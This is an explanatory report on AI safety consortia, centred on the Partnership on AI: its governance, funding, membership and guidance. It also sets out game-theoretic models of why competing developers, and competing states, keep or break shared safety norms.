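# The Partnership on AI and other consortia for safe AI development, and their membership across rival countries

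## What AI safety consortia are and why competitors join them

AI safety consortia are groups of organisations, many of them direct competitors, that work together on how to build, test and release artificial intelligence without causing serious harm. One of the best known, the Partnership on AI, dates from 2016 and brings companies together with universities and charities. Some later groups deal only with frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. These groups produce safety norms, which are shared expectations, enforced or not, about how developers ought to build, test or release AI. Hardly any of their output has the force of law. The leading developers are in the United States and China, whose governments treat AI as a strategic contest, so a norm that only American companies accept does not cover many of the systems that could do harm.

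### Four kinds of body

A multi-stakeholder body draws its members from several sectors, such as companies, universities and civil society (charities, campaign groups, unions and other organisations outside business and government). The Partnership on AI is the usual example. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a global coalition of academic, civil society, industry and media organisations, and notes that the agreements on generative AI it has arranged are non-binding. Such bodies mainly produce guidance. If a member ignores it, the others can criticise that member or ask it to leave, but a company that leaves can stay in business with some loss of standing.

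An industry forum admits only companies in the same business. The main one in this field is the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI developers. Companies that build similar systems can share information that would be of little use to a charity, such as test results or the details of an attack on a model. They can also stop sharing it with a member that breaks its commitments, but they can do little more to enforce them. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models once they are in use, uses the Forum as a reference case for self-regulation and finds that enforcement depends on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies.

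A technical standards body writes specifications that let products from different makers work together or meet a common test. One example is the IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi standards. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) counts it among the institutions that underpin the internet's shared resources. Standards bodies seldom need to punish anyone, because a manufacturer that ignores the Wi-Fi standard ends up with a laptop that cannot connect. AI developers have no such incentive to follow safety standards, since a model runs just as well if its developer skips a test. Safety standards therefore tend to be followed only where a law, a regulator or a large customer requires it.

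Finally, companies can sign voluntary commitments, which are public promises not required by law, without creating an organisation. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord asks for four layers of safety checks, including assessment by outsiders and supervision by independent board members, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. President Trump called it "morally binding". Signatories have no membership to lose, and Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord contains no penalties.

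### Why competitors join

The public does not distinguish very finely between companies in a frightening industry, so one firm's error can harm the others. The management scholars Barnett and King describe this shared risk as a kind of commons problem. The standard precedent is the American chemical industry, which started a joint safety programme, Responsible Care, in 1989 in the hope of repairing its reputation, according to Lenox's *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004). In AI, the same worry is usually called an "AI Three Mile Island", after the American nuclear accident of 1979. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that a careless developer could devastate the whole industry while its competitors bore most of the losses. Each firm therefore has reason to care how its rivals behave, but also to be a little careless itself.

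Companies also save money by working together. A method for checking whether a model will help someone make a weapon costs about as much to invent for one company as for five, and it gives its inventor little to sell. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, lists joint work on shared research and engineering problems as one of four strategies for getting AI companies to cooperate. The others are correcting mistaken beliefs about AI development, opening more of it to oversight, and rewarding companies that stick to ethical and safety standards.

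Companies also have legal reasons to join. If they have already written a workable rule, a legislature may adopt it, or decide that no law is needed because the rule seems to work. Competition law gives them another reason to want government approval, since rivals who make agreements with each other risk looking like a cartel. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes compulsory insurance through a body that the developers would jointly own, partly because a government mandate would shield their agreements on safety practices from antitrust action.

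Members also hope to learn of dangers early. If one developer discovers that its model can do something alarming, or that attackers have found a way round its safeguards, other developers with similar models probably have the same problem and may not know it. An anonymous specialist quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, wanted developers to police each other through a jointly owned insurer, do safety research together and set minimum standards, with government helping competitors to report incidents and share information. The record of the existing bodies suggests that these are not the "very easy things" the specialist thought they were, and the arithmetic below helps explain why.

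### The case that joining is for show

Companies that want safer AI and companies that want to delay a law will sign the same document, so outsiders cannot easily tell them apart. The Carnegie Endowment noticed this difficulty in earlier partnerships between corporations, governments and campaigners, which mixed public services, industry standards and private benefit so thoroughly that their regulatory side was hard to see. The Scholars Strategy Network (2013) judged that the best evidence favours scepticism about purely voluntary regulation as a permanent solution, and warned that activists who put all their energy into voluntary campaigns may weaken government's long-term capacity to limit corporate abuses.

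*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) classes the Partnership on AI, the Frontier Model Forum and the AI Alliance as self-regulation, and advises policymakers not to rely on it. Market incentives push developers to spend too little on safety. Much of the harm would fall on people who are neither developers nor customers, and could exceed what developers are able to pay. The paper also argues that, even if every company behaved well, democratic governments ought to have a say over a technology likely to transform society.

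The September accord is an example of this ambiguity. According to Basu, it formalised industry self-regulation as Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures. On the day of the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility". Its reference to future "laws or regulations" is vague enough to fit both descriptions.

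The accord also does not address how fast the signatories develop AI, the subject on which they compete hardest. Gan models three companies racing while AI takes over AI research, in a scenario that assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Requiring every company to put a quarter of its computing power into safety lowers that to 53.6 per cent. A common rule on how much computing power goes into making models more capable lowers it to 4.1 per cent. These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, and the 75 comes from another group's worked example. The gap between the results is still a reason to check what any set of promises omits.

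Voluntary bodies can still be useful, but a consortium deserves suspicion if it has neither outside pressure nor impartial checks on its members. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that effective programmes face pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and have clear, impartial evaluation of whether members comply, often by third parties.

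### The cooperation problem in numbers

Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they do not compete by abandoning safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers already make carelessness expensive in that industry. Those pressures are weaker in AI because buyers cannot judge how safe a model is, developers struggle to measure it, and the law lags behind the technology. The result is a collective action problem, in which all developers would be better off if everyone held back, but each expects to gain by not doing so.

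This example has two developers, A and B, and a costly safety norm, such as a month of testing before each release. The figures below are invented and show what each developer earns in a period, with A's earnings first.

| | B keeps the norm | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the norm** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A drops it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A and B meet only once, each earns more by dropping the norm. Suppose A thinks B will keep it with probability *p*. Keeping it then earns A an average of 3*p*, and dropping it earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, which is larger whatever *p* is. Complete trust in B does not change this, because A gains the most from dropping the norm when B is certain to keep it.

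Real developers interact repeatedly, which changes their incentives to cooperate. The size of the change depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures what a payoff one period from now is worth today. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 now. A low δ can mean that the developer is impatient or doubts the relationship will last. Suppose that after a single breach, both sides drop the norm in every later period, a threat game theorists call a grim trigger.

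Keeping the norm for ever earns 3 now, 3δ next period, 3δ² after that and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A breach earns 5 now and 1 in every later period, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the norm pays when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

$$\delta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5.$$

A developer that cheats gains an extra 2 at once, but its earnings fall from 5 to 1 once the other side reacts. Dividing the gain of 2 by the fall of 4 gives one half, so a developer that values next period's earnings at least half as much as today's has reason to keep its word.

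If a breach goes unseen for four periods, the cheating developer collects 5 in each of them before the punishment begins, so the punishment is discounted by δ⁴ instead of δ. The condition becomes δ⁴ ≥ 0.5, which raises the threshold for δ to about 0.84. For a developer with a discount factor of 0.8, keeping the norm is worth 15, a breach that the rival spots at once is worth 9, and a breach that stays hidden for four periods is worth about 16.8. This developer therefore keeps the norm if its rival would spot a breach at once, but breaks it if the breach would stay hidden for four periods.

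Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result in a much richer model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the leading model gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, they can sustain mutual restraint but not all-out racing. In between, either outcome can hold, depending on what each firm expects of the other. The model also includes a delay between building a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival sees nothing. In the middle range, restraint then lasts only if the delay is short enough, because a firm that cheats can gain a lasting lead before its rival responds. Outside evaluators who work inside the companies and see unreleased models would shorten the delay.

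A consortium can also change the payoffs. If a developer that breaches the norm loses customers and so earns 4 instead of 5, the threshold in the example falls from a half to a third. If instead both developers come to believe that each would lose 5 a period without the norm, rather than earn 1, the threshold falls to a fifth. Askell and colleagues call these factors "low advantage" and "shared downside". They also list a larger gain from cooperating, a smaller loss for the party that cooperates alone, and trust. Sharing evidence of danger therefore changes members' incentives, because it changes what each expects to lose if the norm collapses.

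### When the rivals are states

Competing companies mostly want to make money, and two companies can do that at once, but a government that thinks about military advantage may count a rival's gain as its own loss. Subtracting the other side's payoff from one's own in the table makes mutual restraint worth 3 − 3 = 0 and mutual breach worth 1 − 1 = 0, while cheating alone is still worth 5. The threshold becomes 5/5, or 1, so no amount of patience sustains the norm. If each side counts only half of the other's gain as a loss, the threshold is 0.78, and a four-period blind spot raises it to 0.94. Askell and colleagues treat attention to relative gains as a misconception that better information could correct. That may be right for firms, but for states preparing for a possible conflict, such attention may reflect an accurate reading of their interests.

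Breaches are also harder to detect across a border. *Beyond Training* notes that several ways of proving what a model's operator has done need a trusted third party, which pure self-regulation does not provide. It is hard to name a third party that both the United States and China would accept. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists sovereignty and verification (checks by someone other than the party making the promise) as persistent obstacles to international limits on AI. Monitoring data centres' electricity use gives at best an indirect sign of a breach.

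"Firms can regulate where nations cannot," Andrew King argues in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, because they span the globe and often have more money than states. But governments can restrict or forbid the contact between firms that this requires, and the United States keeps two relevant lists. The Entity List is a Commerce Department list of organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. The SDN list is a usually stricter Treasury list of people and organisations with which Americans may do almost no business.

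### Limits of the model

The example assumes that everyone can recognise a breach. Askell and colleagues concede that real agreements on responsible development may have no clear line between compliance and breach, that companies can cooperate to varying degrees, and that a company may neglect safety without deciding to. A grim trigger is then dangerous, because one misunderstanding would end cooperation permanently, and a strategy that forgives some breaches works better. The table also has only two players. With many developers, one company's cheating could end an agreement that all the others were keeping, and a company that never joined could undercut all the members.

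Cooperation also depends on developers continuing to interact. Askell and colleagues warn that if AI progress is fast enough for one developer to pull decisively ahead, the contest starts to resemble a one-off interaction, in which a cooperative norm would fail. Their analysis assumes that being first brings a real advantage, though they acknowledge research suggesting that latecomers often do better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable product can all change the outcome.

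## How the Partnership on AI is run, funded and joined

On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, and Google with its London laboratory DeepMind announced the Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society. The encyclopaedia entry *Partnership on AI* names Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind as its interim co-chairs. Apple joined the board in January 2017, along with six directors from outside the companies. Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) lists among them Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union, Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation and Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's top economic adviser. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a digest of the organisation's tax filings, also lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, as a director in 2017.

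The founders wanted to work out best practices for AI, improve public understanding of it and provide an open platform for discussion. The MacArthur Foundation's grant record, *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society*, also lists encouraging socially beneficial uses as an aim.

The Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists eight tenets alongside these purposes. The organisation promises to seek benefits for as many people as possible, to educate and listen to the public, and to support open research on AI's ethical, social, economic and legal implications. It holds that AI research should be accountable to a broad range of people and that AI systems should be understandable. It also promises to include businesses, to maximise AI's benefits while addressing its "potential challenges", and to build trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers.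 The tenets do not contain the word "safety", and none of them requires a company to stop doing anything. That made them easy for competitors to accept, but it also means that nobody could easily show that a company had broken one.

### Who decides what

The bylaws require as many directors from companies as from non-profit organisations, according to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. At first there were six of each, with one seat rotating between Google and DeepMind. About five years after the founding, the board changed its bylaws to allow up to 18 members and to let companies other than the founders hold company seats. A nominations committee of the board looks for new directors, according to the Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*. The published governance rules mention no vote for partners, as the organisation calls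 its members.

By the end of 2024 the board had 19 voting directors, apparently 18 outsiders and the chief executive, Rebecca Finlay. Of the six who joined that year, two came from companies (Microsoft and Capital One) and four from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ford Foundation, the University of Pretoria and Brown University.

Directors approve the overall research and strategic framework but do not decide the conclusions of individual projects. The original design gave leading figures a closer role. The Sociable's *Partnership on AI holds 1st board meeting, research activities to be announced* describes an executive steering committee, under a board of trustees, that would commission and evaluate activities.

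A small staff now does most of the daily work, carrying out research, running workshops and writing guidance. The organisation employed 38 people during 2020, according to the Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023), and 28 during 2024, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026).

Steering committees advise the staff on particular subjects. For the public policy committee, the organisation chose members from industry, academia and civil society, partly to produce "constructive disagreement", according to the Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces Policy Steering Committee*. Other committees deal with philanthropy and companies that use AI in their business. In December 2025 the organisation announced the first members of its European Steering Committee, which is its first regional body and advises on strategy, programmes and partnerships.

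Since October 2025, the Partnership on AI has also had a standing expert council, the SAIGE Council, made up of researchers from several disciplines. According to the Partnership's *Annual Report 2025*, the council's job is to keep the work independent and rigorous. The council is advisory, so it can object to a weak report but has no stated power to stop one.

Staff usually begin work on a publication by bringing partners and outside experts together on a problem that fits the board's framework. In 2024, for example, they and the software platform GitHub assembled more than 50 experts to discuss safeguards for advanced open models, which anyone can download. A report on reducing the risks of such models came out the same year. Staff sometimes publish a draft for public comment first, as they did with guidance for companies that hire outside firms to prepare AI training data. Partners contribute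 to the final document, but no single partner can dictate it under the governance rules. Publication therefore does not show that every partner agrees with a document or will follow it.

### Joining and leaving

An organisation can apply to join at any time of year, and needs the board's approval to become a partner. Corporate partners make an annual charitable contribution, while non-profit partners pay no dues. The published rules do not require partners to adopt the Partnership's guidance, report accidents or let anyone inspect their systems.

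Partners can take on further obligations by endorsing specific documents. Supporters of the Synthetic Media Framework, a set of practices for AI-generated images, sound and video, had to write case studies on how they applied it. The Partnership on AI published 16 of these in 2024, including some from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. Partners can decline to endorse the framework and still keep their membership.

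*Transparency and Governance* sets out no procedure for expelling a partner. The board controls admission and could presumably end a membership too, but there is no published standard that a partner could use to defend itself or that its critics could cite. The best-known departure, by the digital rights group Access Now, was a resignation.

Other members have left with less publicity. Of the 17 industry partners that the Partnership on AI listed in its report on 2020, six were missing from the 2025 list: Accenture, Affectiva, Essence Global, McKinsey, Samsung and SoftBank. The New York Times and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had also dropped off the list. The lists don't include reasons for these absences, which may reflect mergers, lapsed contributions or disagreements.

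### Who the partners are

The organisation had more than 70 partners in 2018, the year Baidu joined, and 98 in 13 countries in 2020. In 2024 it had 126 partners according to the encyclopaedia entry, or 128 according to the annual report, and both put the number of countries at 16. By July 2026 it had more than 150 partners in over 20 countries, according to the Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026).

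Companies have remained a small minority. In 2020 the Partnership on AI had 52 non-profits, 26 academic bodies, 17 companies and three media organisations as partners. The names it published for 2025 include about two dozen companies among some 140 partners, again roughly 17 per cent. Companies' influence depends much more on money and board seats than on their number.

The membership leans heavily towards the United States. The Partnership on AI reported that 25 of its 140 partners had their headquarters in the European Union or Britain in December 2025. Most of the rest were American. The 2025 list also includes three United Nations agencies, the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and a government body, the Korea AI Safety Institute. A government institute can bring ideas directly into public policy, but the Korean institute's membership does not commit South Korea to anything.

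For the safety of frontier models, which companies are missing matters more than how many have joined. The Partnership's 2025 list of partners includes OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or xAI. A meeting of its partners would therefore not bring together even all the leading American developers.

### Where the money comes from

The founding companies and Apple funded the early years with multi-year grants. ProPublica's totals from the Partnership's tax filings, in millions of dollars, show how its finances changed.

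| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

In its first two years the Partnership on AI raised $17.7 million and spent $3.8 million. It then ran a deficit in each of the next five years, which used up more than half of its net assets. Revenue in those five years stayed between $6.0 million and $7.7 million, well below its 2018 revenue. At the end of 2024 its net assets equalled about ten months of spending, so it could operate for a while without one large contributor, but not without most of them.

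Companies supplied 80 per cent of the Partnership's revenue in 2024 and philanthropy 14 per cent. The other 6 per cent roughly matches the $523,230 it received in rent. In 2025 companies supplied 53 per cent and philanthropy 47 per cent.

It is hard to judge dependence from those percentages without knowing total revenue. If revenue in 2025 was the same as in 2024, company money fell from about $7.2 million to $4.8 million, and philanthropic money more than tripled to $4.2 million. If total revenue rose, companies may have cut their giving by less, or not at all. American accounting rules also let a charity count a multi-year grant as income in the year it is promised, so one large grant can distort a single year's split.

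The 2024 tax return covers five years of funding. To show that it has broad support, an American charity of this kind adds up its support over five years and excludes whatever any private donor gave beyond 2 per cent of the total. Total support for 2020 to 2024 was $35.0 million, so the threshold was about $701,000 per donor. The portions of gifts above that threshold came to $15.0 million, or 45 per cent of all contributions. The organisation still passed the test, with 52 per cent of its support counting as public, against a legal minimum of a third.

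The large donors' actual share was higher than 45 per cent, because the calculation leaves out the first $701,000 from each of them. If seven donors crossed the threshold, for example the six original corporate funders and the MacArthur Foundation, they would have given a total of $19.9 million, about 60 per cent of contributions. The public return omits their names, but MacArthur was probably one of them, since it awarded $800,000 in 2020 and $750,000 in 2022.

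MacArthur awarded another $750,000 in 2025. Ford contributed $550,000 between 2023 and 2025, according to the Ford Foundation's *Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society*. Humanity AI, a joint fund whose founders include both foundations, gave a further $500,000 in May 2026 (Partnership on AI, 2026).

### The plan for 2027 to 2031

The Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership* outlines its next strategic plan, which was due to be published in full in August 2026. The plan centres on trust in the "AI value chain", meaning everyone from the developers of a model to the businesses that use it, with a particular focus on human connection, well-being and shared prosperity. In October 2026, the Partnership announced eight new partners working on mental health and well-being, which fits that focus.

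The outline gives the safety of advanced AI less prominence than earlier programmes did. "Safety-Critical AI" was one of the first four working groups in 2018 and one of five areas of work in 2020, whereas the three concerns named for 2027 to 2031 are all social or economic. But the safety of the most capable models was never the organisation's main focus. The original safety group covered AI in any setting where failure could do serious harm, such as hospitals and transport.

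The Partnership on AI also continues its safety work. Its website still lists "AI Safety" as a research heading and prominently features reports there on monitoring AI agents and detecting their failures as they happen. The plan therefore looks like a change of emphasis rather than a withdrawal from safety work. A breakdown of spending would settle the matter, but the 2024 return gives only a single sum of $6.4 million for all programme work.

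Two projects that the Partnership on AI announced in July 2026 could matter more for safety norms than the choice of themes. Organisations will use a public "Global AI Progress Hub" to record what they are doing about responsible AI and what results they see, so the hub relies on what they choose to share. An annual report will assess whether those actions work. Finlay said at the launch that the field lacks "proof", not principles. A working group of partners and outsiders will guide the report, so some of the people overseeing the assessment may come from the organisations it covers. The projects involve more checking than the Partnership on AI has attempted before, but not verification by someone with access to a company's systems.

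### Does company money steer the agenda?

Some facts support the critics who think so. Companies created the organisation, supplied most of its money as recently as 2024 and fill half the board. Horvitz of Microsoft chaired it from 2017 to 2023, and Jerremy Holland of Apple followed him. In 2026 Jatin Aythora of the BBC became the first chair from outside the original corporate funders, according to the Partnership on AI.

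The rules prevent the crudest kind of influence. The organisation accepts its "primary corporate funding" only as general support, so a company cannot use that money to pay for a report on a subject of its choice. Because this rule covers only "primary" funding, other corporate money could come on different terms, but the governance rules also stop directors from changing a project's conclusions to suit their employers.

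Companies' influence over what the organisation studies is harder to rule out. The board approves the research framework, and company directors who vote together can block a change or leave the chief executive with the deciding vote. The 2024 tax return describes a conflict-of-interest policy that requires people to disclose a financial interest in a proposed transaction or arrangement. That policy would not clearly cover a Microsoft employee who votes on research priorities that affect Microsoft. Each company can also reduce its contribution the following year without giving a reason, and the staff know this when they plan their work.

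The organisation's publications are evidence against strong company control. They include guidance on the pay and conditions of workers who prepare training data, and on labelling AI-generated media. Following either can cost its funders money. But if staff held back project proposals because they expected trouble, there would be no public trace, so self-censorship cannot be ruled out from the published work.

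Foundations can influence the organisation in similar ways to companies. Sears was vice-chair from 2018 to 2023, while MacArthur was giving money, and a Ford Foundation official joined the board in 2024, during Ford's grant. Foundations can also direct their money more freely, because the ban on earmarking covers only companies. Ford tied its grant to a named programme on openness and transparency. The new plan's focus on workers and human connection closely matches the purposes of the Humanity AI grant, but the organisation worked on labour questions long before that grant, so the match does not show that the money caused the change. If funders are drawing attention away from the safety of advanced models, though, the pressure is as likely to come from the foundations as from the companies.

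## What the Partnership on AI's guidance has changed

The Partnership on AI's guidance is voluntary, so its influence depends on what companies and governments choose to do with it. The Partnership can point to many citations, but these show only that someone mentioned a publication. It can also point to a fair number of cases in which an organisation says it changed its practice to follow the guidance, which is stronger evidence. The strongest evidence would come from comparing developers' behaviour before and after they adopted the guidance, preferably alongside developers that had not adopted it, but almost none of this evidence exists.

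### What the main publications ask for

ABOUT ML is a set of resources that encourages teams building AI systems to record what a system is for, what data went into it, how they tested it and where it fails. The Partnership on AI says the United Nations' humanitarian office, the software company Intuit and the drug-safety firm Biologit took part in pilots in 2022.

The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership helped to found, opened in 2020 and now holds more than 1,000 reports of AI failures. Users and other outsiders can send in reports, so the database works without developers' cooperation, but it misses any failure that only the developer can see.

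Under the 2021 publication norms, researchers, research lab managers, conferences and journals should consider how others could misuse AI research before publishing it, and be open about the risks they find.

Another paper from 2021 advises companies that commission data enrichment, the paid human work of labelling data and checking AI outputs, which is often done by people on other continents. *Best practices for data enrichment* (Paterson and Hawkins, 2022) reduces the advice to five steps: pay everyone above the local living wage, run a pilot, choose suitable workers, give them tested instructions, and keep a clear channel of communication open.

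The Synthetic Media Framework of 2023 divides responsibility for AI-generated media between the companies that build the tools, the people who create content with them and the platforms that distribute it. Under the framework, all three should obtain consent, avoid listed harmful uses and disclose that AI was involved. Disclosure can be direct, such as a visible label, or indirect, such as a hidden watermark that software can read. The ten organisations that backed the framework at its launch included Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok, and Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later, according to Meedan, a non-profit that also supports it. The Partnership states in *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* that it will not audit or certify supporters.

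### How the deployment guidance works

Of the Partnership's guidance, its guidelines for deploying foundation models, which are trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, deal most directly with the safety problems of frontier AI. The October 2023 draft, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, has 22 guidelines, ranging from scanning for new dangers to disclosing severe labour-market risks. Most come with "baseline" practices, the suggested minimum, and "recommended" practices that go further.

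How many guidelines apply depends on what the model can do and who can get hold of it. On the website for the guidance, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a developer first picks one of three levels of capability. A specialised model might only generate music, an advanced model might be a general chatbot, and a frontier model goes well beyond the existing state of the art. The developer then picks one of four types of release. In an open release, anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model themselves. With restricted access, customers use a model that stays on servers the company controls. A research release demonstrates a technique, and a closed model stays inside the company apart from a few outside testers. These are five of the possible combinations:

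| Capability | Release | Guidelines that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | Closed | 5 |
| Specialised | Open | 10 |
| Advanced | Research | 10 |
| Frontier | Restricted | 22 |
| Frontier | Open | None listed; start with restricted access |

All 22 guidelines in the Partnership's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) apply to a company that plans to build a frontier model that can operate a computer for customers, and to sell access through its own servers. The first guidelines apply before any training. The company should forecast what the model will be able to do, secure its systems against theft, and write a "pre-systems card" setting out its plans for data, testing and safety. It should then build and test a smaller version before scaling up. The guidance lists a written argument that the model is safe enough to develop at all only as a recommended practice.

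Before release, the company should test the model and give outside evaluators enough access, computing power and time to do the same. If the evaluators find that the model can break into ordinary business networks, the company should address the risk and change its release plans, for example by checking customers' identities, limiting how fast they can use the model, filtering its outputs or starting with a small trial. It should also publish its test results and the model's main ingredients, except for details that would be dangerous to reveal.

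After release, the company should watch for misuse, notify regulators and partners of critical incidents, and have criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring the model. But the checklist doesn't set a level of hacking ability at which the company must stop a release. Deciding when to withhold a model is the hardest judgement, and the company has to make it in advance in its own safety framework, the rules it publishes on testing for dangerous capabilities.

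If the company wanted to release the weights instead, the Partnership would advise it to restrict access at first and open it only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. For less capable open models, the Partnership's 2024 companion checklist divides the work among the original developer, those who adapt the model, the sites that host it and application makers. The original developer might retrain its model to misbehave, to test how easily others could do the same. It can also attach a licence that forbids harmful uses, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

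The scheme has two weak points. First, closed models have the fewest guidelines, and the five for an advanced closed model include neither outside evaluation nor public reporting. This suits dangers that come from customers, but not the harm a company can do by using a powerful model for its own work. The Partnership partly addressed this in 2024 with a separate checklist for frontier models that companies build into their products without releasing them. Second, the scheme defines "frontier" more narrowly than usual. The website lists GPT-4, Claude and ChatGPT as examples of the middle level, and its only example of a frontier model is "extremely large multimodal models". The full set of 22 guidelines therefore applied to no product that the Partnership named when it appeared.

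### Citations by governments and companies

The White House cited ABOUT ML in its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in 2022. In 2024 five American agencies cited the Partnership's policy work, including the Departments of Labor and State and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance for the US government. NIST also cited a Partnership report published in 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the deployment guidance in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

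Companies also cite the guidance. Meta cited the publication norms in 2022 when it released OPT-175B, a large language model. This is better evidence than a mention in a government report because Meta linked the norms to a decision about a specific model. But Meta had its own reasons to share its research, and the citation alone doesn't show whether it would have released the model differently without the norms.

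Government citations could matter more in the long run, because officials can turn voluntary advice into rules. The Partnership helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission approved in 2025 as a way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Many other organisations also contributed, so crediting the Partnership with a change would mean tracing a requirement in the code to its guidance and finding a developer that changed its practices to meet that requirement.

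### Adoption that organisations report themselves

The most detailed case of adoption is DeepMind's. The laboratory already had an ethics committee for experiments on people, but the committee's rules assumed volunteers who could drop out freely, whereas data workers are paid for finishing tasks. Jindal (2022), in *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer*, describes how staff from the Partnership and DeepMind wrote two pages of guidelines for data work. They added a checklist for clear instructions, a table comparing suppliers of data work and a spreadsheet of local living wages. After two research teams had tried these out, DeepMind introduced them across the organisation.

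DeepMind also changed its review process to separate data work from behavioural research at the start and send each to suitable reviewers. It decided to use suppliers only in regions where workers would receive cash instead of gift cards or vouchers, according to the Partnership's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration*. The Partnership acknowledges in *Reactions, Impact, and Next Steps* that some researchers worried about the extra cost and time. Their worries make the account more believable, since rules that only described existing practice would not have added any.

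But both published accounts come from organisations that ran the project. Paterson and Hawkins, writing for DeepMind, credit the changes with faster approvals and a better experience for workers, but give no figures for either. Pay records from before and after the changes, or a survey of the workers, would have made it possible to measure the effects. It would also be useful to check whether the policy survived DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google's other main AI research group, since a policy can easily lapse in a reorganisation.

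The Synthetic Media Framework has produced more cases, with less detail on each. All 18 of its supporters have written case studies. According to the Partnership on AI, for example, Adobe used the framework as guidance when it built direct and indirect disclosure into its image generator, Firefly. Adobe had already been promoting such disclosure for several years, so it might well have done the same without the framework. The Partnership calls the case studies a "limited sample" in *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*.

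Google's contribution is more informative because the company partly disagrees with a popular remedy. *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure* recommends prominent labels where deceptive content could do serious harm, but warns that labels that show only whether AI made or edited something can leave people worse at judging what to trust. Such a case study can improve the next version of the guidance even if it proves little about the effect of the current one.

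### The standard that grew out of a partners' meeting

A discussion among members, rather than a publication, may have produced one of the Partnership's larger effects. At the third meeting of all partners, in 2019, members discussed how to show where a piece of media had come from, and the Partnership credits those conversations with inspiring the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) reports that Adobe, Microsoft, Twitter and the New York Times led an initiative in 2020 to attach such information to images, and that this initiative later developed into the C2PA's open technical standard.

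Under the standard, a camera or editing program attaches a record of how it made or altered a file and signs the record cryptographically. Other software can then check the signature to detect whether anyone has since tampered with the file. The record shows where a picture came from and what happened to it, but not whether the picture is misleading. People can also remove the record, for instance by taking a screenshot.

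The Partnership itself claims that C2PA began there, but the companies involved might have found each other elsewhere, since they shared a commercial interest in the problem and a US election was approaching. The claim is still plausible because competitors, newsrooms and campaigners rarely met in 2019, and a provenance standard is of little use unless both toolmakers and publishers adopt it. As with Wi-Fi, this need for joint adoption gave the partners a reason to follow through.

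### What the participants think

Leibowicz interviewed 23 people for an hour each about how organisations govern synthetic media, then sorted their answers into recurring themes. Thirteen came from companies, newsrooms and civil society groups that had taken part in at least one of two Partnership projects. The first oversaw Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build software that spots AI-made videos, and the second was the Synthetic Media Framework. The other ten were policymakers from North America and Europe who had taken part in neither.

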